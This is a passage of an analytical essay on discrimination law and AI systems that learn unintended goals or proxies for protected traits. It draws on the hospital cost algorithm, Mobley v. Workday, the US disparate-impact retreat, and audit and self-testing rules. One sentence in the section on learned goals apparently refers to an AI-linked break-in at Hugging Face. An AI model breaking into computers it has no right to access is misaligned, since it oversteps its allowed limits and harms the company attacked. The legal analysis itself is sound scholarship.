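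Once the claimant has proved the disparity, the employer must show that the screen is job related and consistent with business necessity. Suppose the employer shows that applicants who passed stayed in the job longer, which is what it trained the software to predict. The claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt. The alternative might be software trained to predict the quality of people's work. If it picked equally good recruits and passed 280 men and 252 women, the ratio would be 0.90. A claimant could complete all three steps without finding out which features of an application the original software had learned to reward.

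### How a system rebuilds a trait it never saw

The software in this example may never have received anyone's sex as an input. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, explain why leaving a trait out of the data often doesn't stop it from affecting decisions. Training favours any pattern that improves prediction. If the missing trait carries information about the outcome that the other data doesn't capture directly, the system predicts better by building a substitute from data that correlates with the trait. When engineers remove an obvious substitute, such as a postcode, the system finds less obvious ones.

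Prince and Schwarcz call this proxy discrimination. Their "proxy" stands in for a trait of the person being judged, whereas cost in the hospital algorithm stood in for what the makers wanted to measure.

Not every disparity arises in this way. In their example, a life insurer's system charges more to members of a Facebook group that wants African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are linked to certain cancers. One can test what the group is standing in for with a formula such as

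predicted claims = a + b × group membership + c × gene variant.

If the formula included the gene variant, b would probably fall to about zero, because membership predicts claims only by revealing genetic risk. If the formula included race instead, b would probably change little. The system is therefore using the group as a stand-in for genes but not for race, even though African Americans may pay more as a result.

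Better data can solve the problem of proxy discrimination for some traits. If a trait predicts the outcome only because it correlates with something measurable, such as having a degree, a system with that information no longer needs a proxy for the trait. This doesn't work for genes or existing illnesses, which affect an insurer's costs directly. Prince and Schwarcz therefore expect more proxy discrimination as systems improve, wherever the law forbids using a trait that itself predicts what the firm cares about.

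Past spending would still predict future spending among patients of the same race, so by this test the hospital algorithm was probably not using it mainly to detect race. The harm came chiefly from choosing cost as the target, and a search for inputs that were hidden stand-ins for race could have missed it.

### Is it enough to predict the wrong thing accurately?

The hospital algorithm predicted cost well. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. If accurately predicting the chosen target were enough to justify an algorithm, the vendor could have justified this one.

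Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that American law comes close to accepting a model's predictive accuracy as a defense. Courts have treated a practice as a business necessity when it predicts job performance, and machine learning is designed to make such predictions. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich replied in *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2017), a mock judicial opinion about police hiring in the world of the film *Zootopia*. They would require the employer to explain why its model's scores predict good police work, because the scores might only reflect an applicant's species.

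However, explaining a model's predictions doesn't help much if the target is wrong. The hospital vendor could have explained its predictions well, since sick people tend to need expensive care. A justification must show both that the score predicts the target and that the target fits the purpose of the decision, and accuracy establishes only the first.

The Supreme Court has treated the second link differently in two cases. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), an employer defended its tests by showing that scores matched supervisors' rankings of its workers. The Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been ranking. A year later, in *Washington v. Davis*, the Court accepted a verbal test for police recruits that predicted their performance in training school, without proof that it predicted their performance as officers. *Albemarle* is the better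 guide for a learned proxy, because recruits must complete training before they become officers, whereas people can be ill without having high medical bills.

The Justice Department favours a much looser test. Its Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026), would require an employer to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Predicting cost would easily pass. The opinion also presumes that practices are job related, which is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act's requirement that employers prove it.

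Even under the looser test, a claimant could propose a better target for the algorithm to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm predicting active chronic conditions would have nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. But the alternative must serve the defendant's purpose equally well. Predicting illness is clearly better if a court accepts that the purpose was to find the sickest patients. If the court accepts that the purpose was to find the most expensive ones, no alternative will do better than predicting cost. The vendor therefore has a strong incentive to describe its purpose in terms of whatever its software predicts.

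An American patient might not be able to make this argument. Title VII covers only employment. Title VI of the same Act prohibits race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including most hospitals, but in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue under it over disparate impact. In a 2024 rule, the health department extended nondiscrimination duties to software that supports decisions about patients, but according to Swisher it declined to address proxy discrimination explicitly. The best-documented case of a harmful learned score therefore fits poorly into the federal law that seems most relevant to it.

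### British claimants don't have to explain the disparity

Section 19 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 applies to hospitals and other service providers as well as employers. A rule or practice that applies to everyone is indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage and the defendant can't prove that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. European Union law uses almost the same test.

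*Essop v Home Office* (2017) shows how well discrimination law suits a system that nobody fully understands. Civil servants had to pass a skills test to be promoted. A report for the Home Office found that ethnic minority candidates passed at 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Court of Appeal had said that the claimants must prove the reason, but the Supreme Court held that they only had to show that the test disadvantaged the group and that they had suffered the same disadvantage. The Home Office could still defeat an individual claim by showing that the candidate had failed for some other reason, such as not preparing.

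If a trained model replaced the skills test, a claimant would need the model's results for each group but not its weights. The organisation that chose the model would then have to justify it, and would have trouble showing that its use was proportionate if it couldn't explain what the model was measuring. The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Danfoss* (1989), which concerned a pay system that employees could not understand. Once women showed that their average pay was lower across a fairly large group, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate.

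Claimants still have to obtain the statistics. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant was not entitled to information about the person hired, but that a court could take the employer's silence into account.

The same court's decision in *CHEZ* (2015) matters because the stand-ins an AI system learns for a protected trait rarely affect only one group. A Bulgarian electricity company had put meters in a mainly Roma district on poles, six or seven metres up, saying that people there tampered with them. Elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 metres. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, could not read her meter. The court allowed her to rely on the discrimination against her neighbours because she had suffered from the same measure. The policy would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to ethnicity.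 Otherwise, it would be indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it.

Britain added a similar rule to the Equality Act in January 2024. The rule might help a white patient whose medical bills understated her illness because, like many of the Black patients, she had trouble getting care. A Black patient in Britain could rely on section 19 itself. The hospital would have to justify using the software, and under British case law, saving money alone is not a legitimate aim.

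### When the stand-in matches the trait exactly

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and British law does not require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free because it wanted to help people living on pensions. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so Mr James had to pay and his wife did not, although both were 61. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that the council had discriminated directly, because Mr James would have got in free if he had been a woman.

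Under British law, a defendant can justify indirect discrimination but generally not direct discrimination, unless it is based on age. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers have been too quick to treat all algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. If a system relies on a feature that corresponds exactly to a protected trait, as pension age did to sex within that age range, its accuracy and the good intentions behind it are no defence. They make a similar argument about systems that reproduce the prejudice of the people whose decisions they learned from.

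The argument probably applies to fewer learned goals than it first appears to. A proxy built from hundreds of features will usually match a protected trait only partly, and a court may see it as a neutral criterion that disadvantages one group more than others. On this view, the hospital algorithm would be a case of indirect discrimination, because many Black patients have high medical costs and many white patients have low ones.

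In the American case *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), which Prince and Schwarcz discuss, the Supreme Court held that firing a man because his pension was about to vest was not in itself age discrimination, since years of service are distinct from age. The result would have been different if the employer had targeted workers with that pension status because it assumed they were old. This exception depends on what someone at the company was thinking, so it will seldom cover a proxy for age that an AI system found on its own.

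### Mobley v. Workday and the liability of vendors

Discrimination laws were written with employers and landlords in mind, but a software company usually supplies the system that learned the unintended goal. *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023, is the leading case on whether such a company is liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers using Workday's platform. All of them rejected him, sometimes by email at about two in the morning. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue.

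Workday argued that it was not an employer. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge, Rita Lin, refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because it did not recruit candidates. But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent, since they had plausibly given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. On that reasoning, a vendor may be liable for what its product has learned if the product does the initial screening, but is unlikely to be liable if it only stores applications.

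California law may hold vendors liable more directly. In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under the state's employment discrimination law, relying on a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, that decision makes Workday responsible for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable. The ruling could also help applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

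The claims have grown to cover race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a group action, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. Some federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

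The claimants' main problem now is proving the disparity. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed their request to sue as nationwide classes and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000, and that the claimants' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery did not include ages. The applicant data belongs to Workday's customers, and in May a magistrate judge declined to make Workday produce it. She also ruled that lawyer-client privilege protected Workday's internal bias tests.

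Workday also argues that the claimants' own declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But most applicants for most jobs get rejection or silence, so the comparison means little without the rates. The argument would be strong if older applicants had done equally badly at both kinds of employer. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

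### What an unintended effect costs

Even a worker who wins a disparate impact claim may not recover much. Under Title VII, a worker who proves intentional discrimination can recover damages for distress and punitive damages, up to a combined $300,000 from the largest employers. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 doesn't allow either type of damages for disparate impact, but a court can still order the employer to change the practice, hire people, pay lost wages and cover legal fees.

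In the screening example, if women had passed at the men's rate, 300 would have passed instead of 210, so 90 lost a chance at a job. If the company hires one in ten of those who pass, the women lost nine jobs. At $50,000 in lost wages per job, the company owes $450,000. Nobody can tell which nine women would have been hired, so courts have sometimes divided the total among everyone affected. Each of the 290 women who failed would then get about $1,550.

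That is too little for one woman to hire a lawyer and a statistician, which is why Workday is trying so hard to stop people from suing as a group. But dividing the total solves a problem that defeats many negligence claims, because no woman has to prove that she would have got a job. The same method would suit the patients the hospital algorithm passed over.

The limit on damages applies only to employment. The Fair Housing Act allows compensatory and punitive damages and makes no exception for disparate impact. In Britain, a tribunal that finds unintentional indirect discrimination must first consider a declaration or recommendation, but can then award compensation, including for injured feelings.

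### The federal retreat since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact liability as far as they could. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close every investigation that depended on it. One closed case concerned Leah Cross, an Amazon driver who alleged that delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this affected women more. She sued the EEOC, but in November 2025 a judge ruled that she had no standing to challenge its enforcement decisions. Maatman and colleagues report that the court suggested she could sue Amazon herself.

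Other agencies then began withdrawing their rules. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and the federal housing department published a proposal on its own disparate impact rules the next month (HUD, 2026). New credit regulations that took effect on 21 July 2026 dropped the provisions supporting disparate impact claims against lenders, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports a similar change for schools that week.

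The Office of Legal Counsel took the most sweeping step in June, when it argued in an opinion that Title VII prohibits only practices showing a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, because a broader rule pushes employers to make decisions by race. If courts agreed, disparate impact would become a way to prove hidden intent. It would be nearly useless against learned goals, since a system can find a harmful pattern that no one intended. The opinion doesn't bind courts, and it relies on a view of the law's purpose that the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*.

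The EEOC is also giving up some of its tools. It has moved to withdraw the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July it voted two to one to propose ending a 1966 requirement that larger employers report the race and sex of their workforce each year. Greene (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the public would then have less information about workplaces. Such data can matter in court. In *Mobley*, the magistrate judge ordered Workday to hand over its own reports because it hires with the same tools, which makes the reports relevant to what it knew about possible disparities.

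The retreat has still changed less for AI discrimination than for other kinds, because the EEOC had done so little about it. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency had never sued an employer over AI even before the president's order, though it did file a brief supporting Mobley. As National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes, people can still sue under Title VII, and the Justice Department's opinion does not affect state claims. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep checking for disparate impact because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still cover it.

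Some states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if they did not intend it. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. The president's order told officials to look for ways to override state rules on disparate impact, so these laws may also face challenges.

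Banks and colleagues see a longer-lasting threat in the Supreme Court. Its majority increasingly reads the Constitution as forbidding governments to consider race even to reduce inequality, and it could extend that reasoning to laws that make firms pay attention to racial outcomes. Claims about age and disability are less at risk because the Constitution gives governments much more freedom to treat people differently based on those traits. A court could therefore one day strike down the part of the law that covers racial outcomes, which best fits the hospital algorithm, but still allow older applicants' age claims against Workday.

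### Learned goals that don't divide people by race or sex

Discrimination law judges a system by its results, so a claimant can win without knowing what goal the system learned. This approach would be just as useful when the goal has nothing to do with a protected trait. Suppose the hospital algorithm had underestimated the needs of patients who live far from a clinic, because they see doctors less often and have smaller bills. Comparing its scores with health records would still reveal the fault. A court could then ask the vendor to justify its target, and ask whether a different one would have worked as well. European product liability law already shifts the burden of proof in a similar way in injury cases.

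But distance from a clinic isn't a protected characteristic, so those patients could win a discrimination claim only if distance coincided with one, for example if most of them were old or belonged to an ethnic minority. Discrimination law wouldn't prohibit an algorithm that underrated every patient equally, however many people it harmed.

In a discrimination case, the court can compare the women's pass rate with the men's, so it does not have to decide how many applicants deserved to pass. If a fault affects everybody, there is no such group to compare, and the court would need another standard, such as the patients' actual health or the hospital's purpose in buying the software. For the break-in at Hugging Face, the standard is obvious, because nobody is entitled to break into another company's computers. For a risk score, a court would have to decide what the score was supposed to measure,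 and the firm that chose the target would usually have written most of the evidence.

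## Does discrimination law reward or punish firms that test their own systems?

A claimant in an indirect discrimination case has to compare how a system treats different groups, and the firm using the system can often make that comparison first. A firm that finds a disparity before launch can choose another model, but one that finds it in a system already in use may have produced statistics that a claimant would otherwise struggle to get.

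### The case that testing pays

Liability for disparate impact depends on results, so a firm that never checked its hiring software can owe as much back pay as one that checked and did nothing. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, argues that this liability gives developers a reason to test before anyone is harmed.

Testing can also help a firm defend itself. A claimant can win by identifying an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity that the employer refuses to adopt. Developers can often train several models that predict about equally well but favour different people ("model multiplicity"). If the claimant's expert produces a fairer model, a firm that compared several and kept the results can use them to explain its choice, which a firm that trained only one cannot do. However, a firm that made no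 comparison can still argue that it never "refused" an alternative, because nobody offered it one before the lawsuit.

A search for less discriminatory versions of a model can end in a dispute about accuracy, as it did at Upstart, which uses AI to make lending decisions. Campaigners said its model would charge a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, almost $3,500 more for a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University. Upstart appointed a civil rights law firm as an independent monitor. The monitor found no proxies for race in the model, but it found lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified less discriminatory versions. Upstart followed the monitor's advice on testing but kept its model, saying the changes would make it less accurate. The monitor thought the loss of accuracy was too small to matter and that a court would require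 the change.

Xiang, in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, expects claimants to struggle with this step, because adjusting a model that is already as accurate as possible on its data generally makes it less accurate. This is a serious obstacle when everyone accepts what the model should predict, but it wouldn't have defeated a claim over the hospital algorithm, which had the wrong target.

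Firms have also paid for not testing. In July 2025 Earnest, a student lender, settled for $2.5m with the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that its AI was more likely to reject Black and Hispanic applicants or offer them worse terms. The attorney general specifically criticised Earnest for failing to test its models for disparate impact, according to the Leadership Conference, and the company agreed to test them in future.

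### Are algorithms easier to catch than people?

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than the human decision-makers it was written for. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court would not let about 1.5 million women sue together, because thousands of managers had made decisions in their own ways and the women could not point to a common practice. A model, by contrast, applies the same weights to everyone, and the judge in *Mobley* accordingly described Workday's system as a "unified policy".

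Anyone with access to a model can also rerun it with different inputs or measure what a proposed alternative would do, which isn't possible with a manager's judgment. Kim and Eisler add that a model's opacity hurts the defendant, who still has to justify the model.

They probably overstate how uniform these systems are, since developers update them and Workday says its customers choose which features to switch on. A bigger difficulty is that few people have brought such cases. Kim and Eisler say this is because applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own result. Applicants' lack of information also weakens the firm's reason to test, because its own audit may be the only way to expose a disparity.

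### Why an audit can look dangerous

To compare groups, a firm needs data on who belongs to them. According to Xiang, the people checking algorithms for bias rarely have this data outside the sectors where the law requires firms to collect it. Firms worry that holding data on race or sex will invite the accusation that they used it.

A 2019 federal housing proposal would have given firms even less reason to test their systems. It would have protected firms from disparate impact claims if their algorithms did not rely on protected traits or close substitutes for them. A firm could have qualified without checking its results by group, even though a system can infer a missing trait from other data. The housing department dropped this protection from its final rule in 2020.

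Audit results can also help a claimant. In the earlier hiring example, an internal table of pass rates for men and women would give the claimant most of the evidence needed for the first step of the case. Because the model applies the same rule to everyone, one table covers every applicant it scored.

Still, knowing about a disparity is less risky for a firm under discrimination law than knowing about a danger is under tort law, where it can lead to punitive damages. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that intentional discrimination means acting at least partly because of the effect on a group, not merely despite it. Age claims carry more risk, because a court may double a worker's lost pay if the employer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly disregarded the possibility. An employer that had good reason to check and chose not to can also count as reckless.

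### New Haven's discarded exam

Correcting a disparity can lead to a lawsuit too. Under the results of promotion exams held by the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, only white and Hispanic firefighters would have been promoted. The city discarded the results, saying it feared a disparate impact claim. Firefighters who had done well sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the city had intentionally discriminated against them. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The disparity in New Haven was large, but the exams were relevant to the job and the city could not point to an equally good alternative.

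*Ricci* therefore gives an employer that tests its system a reason to test thoroughly. To justify a correction, the employer needs strong evidence about the system's relevance to the job and the available alternatives, as well as the pass rates. But anyone the system has already rejected would need the same evidence to make a case against the employer.

Some computer scientists have concluded from *Ricci* that a developer can't correct a model for bias after training it. Xiang thinks this reads too much into the decision. The firefighters had spent a lot of time and money preparing for the exams, whereas people seldom study for an algorithm, and developers change their models all the time. The Court also didn't object to New Haven choosing a racially balanced panel of assessors. It said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. A firm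 that compares several models before launch and picks the fairest is doing much the same thing, and it takes away no score that an applicant has already earned.

A system already in use is a harder case. Replacing the model for next month's applicants is like redesigning an exam, but a firm that rescores people who have already passed is doing something closer to what New Haven did. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also prohibits employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, so a firm can't add points to the women's scores. It has a better defence if it retrains the model to predict something more relevant and applies the same rule to everyone.

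Xiang describes a correction that falls somewhere in between. Suppose a company's managers promoted too few women in the past. The company could build a model of how those managers judged men, apply it to the women's records, and train its new system on the corrected decisions. A court could reasonably emphasise either that the new system could then judge men and women by the same standard, or that the company altered its training data because of sex.

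The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view in its June 2026 opinion. It treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. It also says that refusing an alternative that works just as well can support a strong inference of discrimination. An employer that searches for and finds a fairer model could therefore face a claim whether it adopts or rejects that model, while an employer that never searched would avoid both claims.

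The opinion sets age claims aside, and courts may reject its reasoning. But the risk comes from the Supreme Court as well as the current administration. Kim and Eisler concede that the Court's recent decisions on race could prevent firms from fixing the problems that better detection reveals. Xiang published her more hopeful reading in 2021, before those decisions. The safest correction is one the firm would have good reason to make anyway. For example, a vendor could switch from predicting cost to predicting illness because the programme exists to help sick people, regardless of the effect on racial balance.

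### A privilege for lenders that test themselves

In the 1990s Congress tried to make testing safer for lenders by creating a privilege, a right to withhold evidence that a court could otherwise demand. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997) put it into effect, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers it. The table summarises the terms in the CFPB's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*.

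| Term of the privilege | Consequence for a lender testing an AI model |
|---|---|
| The test must be voluntary and designed to check compliance with federal credit discrimination law | A general accuracy check that happens to reveal a disparity gets no protection |
| The test must create information that the lender could not derive from its existing records | Made-up applications can qualify, but a statistical analysis of past loans cannot |
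| If a violation is more likely than not, the lender must take action likely to fix its cause and effects | It must compensate applicants whom the test identifies as victims, but need not search for others |
| The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results or uses them in its defence | It can mention that it ran a test, but can't rely on a good result and keep the privilege |
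| The privilege covers only proceedings under the federal credit law | Someone who sues only under state law may obtain the results |

The requirement for new information excludes the most useful test. To find a learned proxy, a lender would normally run past applicants through the model and compare each group's outcomes with how well its members repaid, but all of that data comes from loan files. Made-up applicants are a poor substitute. If the model never sees names, two applications that differ only in the name will get the same score, even if the model uses other data as a proxy for race. A realistic invented population might reveal the proxy, but if the lender based it on its own files, a court might find that the results came from those files.

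BankersOnline complained that the original proposal defined self-tests so narrowly that it protected only mystery shopping and no compliance audits. The U.S. Code's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* leaves that definition to regulators, so the CFPB could widen it without new legislation.

The privilege still exists but is less useful to lenders than it was. Under the CFPB's July 2026 rule, an unintended disparity no longer violates federal credit law. Because the duty to correct applies only to likely violations, a lender could now run a qualifying test, find such a disparity, leave it uncorrected and still keep the results out of federal credit cases. Even before the rule, the CFPB had stopped looking for disparate impact when it supervised lenders, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The privilege therefore protects lenders mainly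 against federal claims that have become unlikely, and it offers no protection in a case brought only under state law.

The Fair Housing Act contains a similar privilege, and Code of Federal Regulations (2012) sets out much the same duty to correct the cause of a likely violation. The privilege covers only mortgage lending, so a landlord that tests its tenant-screening software gets no protection. It is more useful to mortgage lenders than to other lenders because the Act still allows disparate impact claims. The housing department can't remove that liability by withdrawing its own rule, and as of August 2026 it had only proposed to do so.

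That month HUD, the housing department, also proposed ending disparate impact liability for organisations it funds. One of its reasons was that the liability makes these organisations pay to investigate disparities they might not otherwise know about. The Leadership Conference regards this pressure to investigate as one of the doctrine's main benefits.

### Reasonable efforts in hospitals

Federal health rules, by contrast, require hospitals to look for decision tools that might discriminate. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under rules issued in 2024, these programmes must make "reasonable efforts" to identify decision tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected trait, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). When the health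 department judges those efforts, it considers whether a hospital has a process for evaluating its tools, which might include questioning the developer or reading medical journals (Mintz, *OCR, CMS Issue New ACA Section 1557 Final Rule*, 2024).

Checking a system's inputs is a poor way to find proxies it has learned for traits it was never given. The hospital algorithm did not use race, but it did use age and sex, so the duty would probably have applied to it anyway. A hospital that then read the journals would have found the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. But a hospital has no duty to identify a tool that uses none of the listed inputs, although the general ban on discrimination still applies. The duty also falls on the hospital, which may know much less about the tool than the vendor that trained it.

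A court struck down other parts of the 2024 rules in October 2025, but HHS (2026), the federal health department, confirmed in June that the rest remain in force. A month later the department removed disparate impact liability from its separate Title VI rules, with immediate effect and without asking for comments, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). Hospitals still have to make reasonable efforts, but the department seems unlikely to punish one for missing a racial disparity that nobody intended.

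### California gives credit for a good response

California's employment rules on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, let a court consider whether an employer tested its system for bias when someone claims that the system discriminated. The court can also consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, the results, and what the employer did about them. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years.

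Under these rules, a token test earns little credit because the quality of the testing counts, and an employer's failure to test can be held against it. The other rules are weak on both points. But good testing does not guarantee that a claim will fail, and the rules don't keep bad results secret. It is also unclear how testing helps in a disparate impact case, where the employer's care is not normally a defence. Presumably it helps show that the system is job related and that no better alternative was available.

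An employer in California has the most to gain from testing its system before launch, when it can respond to a bad result at little cost. The rules give an employer less reason to test once its system has rejected thousands of people, because a good response at that point would not cancel what it owes them.

### Europe's permission to use sensitive data

European firms face stricter limits on the data they can use to test for discrimination. EU data protection law prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not on that list, so firms can test for age and sex disparities more easily.

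Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. To support this duty, it makes an exception that lets them process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other organisations, and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

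The exception makes an audit possible but does not keep its results confidential. Deleting the data protects the people it describes, but may also prevent a later claimant from repeating the test. The EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it also proposed extending the exception to firms that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk class.

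### Testing when hardly anyone sues

How much these rules matter depends on how likely anyone is to enforce them. In the earlier example, the hiring software's disparity would cost the employer $450,000 in lost wages. Suppose that before launch there is a 50% chance that the software has this disparity, that an audit costs $20,000, and that switching to an equally good model costs $10,000. Testing, and switching if necessary, costs the employer $25,000 on average. Not testing costs it $225,000 times the chance that women who lost out would sue successfully, so testing is cheaper only if that chance is above 11%.

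The risk from *Ricci* raises the threshold. In the earlier example, the fairer model passed 20 fewer men, so two fewer men would be hired. If a court found the switch to be intentional discrimination, the employer could owe $100,000 in wages and, if it was among the largest employers, up to $600,000 in other damages. Even a 5% chance of that outcome adds $17,500 to the average cost of testing. The women's chance of success would then have to be above 19%. Clear protection for choosing between models before launch would bring that threshold back to 11%.

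A privilege doesn't make testing worthwhile for a firm that faces almost no chance of a successful claim, because not measuring a disparity is a cheaper way to keep it hidden. The federal retreat has pushed American firms toward not testing, especially for racial disparities. Earnest's settlement shows that a state can still make a firm regret not testing, and so can private claimants if they can get the data.

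A duty to test depends less on victims coming forward. An official can ask to see an audit without first finding anyone the system harmed, and a missing audit is much easier to detect than a hidden disparity. But someone still has to ask for the audit and read it closely enough to tell whether the firm really looked for disparities.

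## What do firms do in practice when testing could create liability?

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, so it offers unusually direct evidence of how firms respond to a duty to test. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor compare the results by sex and race every year. The employer must also post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with a bad result can comply by publishing it, but someone suing for discrimination could then use the published figures.

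### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for these audits in autumn 2023. They searched each employer's website and job listings for up to 30 minutes, as a determined applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Of the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so these figures don't show that 95% of them broke it. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Other employers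 may have had no such tool, or may still have been looking for an auditor. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a firm is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

The contents of the published audits are better evidence that liability mattered. Only nine of the 386 ratios reported fell below the four-fifths level, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report showing ratios below four-fifths for two groups. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may consider breaking the law less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination claim. The maximum fine comes to $547,500 a year, and a large lawsuit could cost much more.

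If that is right, these firms were willing to test but not to disclose. But the interviews are weak evidence of how common this is, because auditors have a commercial interest in saying that tools need auditing.

A longer search found more audits but the same general pattern. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports up to early November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of them use software to track applicants, not all of which falls under the law.

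Many of the passing results also depended on incomplete data. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.8. If it also rejected 20 women who had not stated their sex, the true ratio is 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often hide a result below four-fifths. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results.

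The state comptroller reviewed the city agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency.

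The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and now has more money, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before investigators contact them. The low publication rates come from a period when firms had little reason to expect a fine, so the rates could rise.

Most employers lease their hiring software, so the New York evidence applies more to deployers than to developers. A company that trains a frontier model can't easily claim to have no model worth testing. But it could use the same kind of discretion if a law let it decide which risks were serious enough to test for.

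### Research inside social media companies

Social media companies are closer to AI developers, because they build their own systems and employ researchers to study them. Their recommendation systems choose posts largely by predicting what will keep people engaged, a proxy for what people value.

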